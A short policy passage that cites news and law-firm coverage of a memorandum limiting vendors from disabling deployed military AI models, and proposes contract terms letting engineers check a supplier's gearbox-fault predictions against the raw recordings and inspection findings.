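NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* lists material modifications among the actions the memorandum addresses. These provisions may give the government more control over whether a model keeps running and when it changes, but a service with that control may still lack the readings it needs to check an answer.

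A contract could require the supplier to provide the original recordings from flagged and unflagged gearboxes, along with each prediction, its probability, the threshold and the model's version number. The supplier would not have to share its source code. Engineers could then check for themselves whether the predictions matched the inspection findings.
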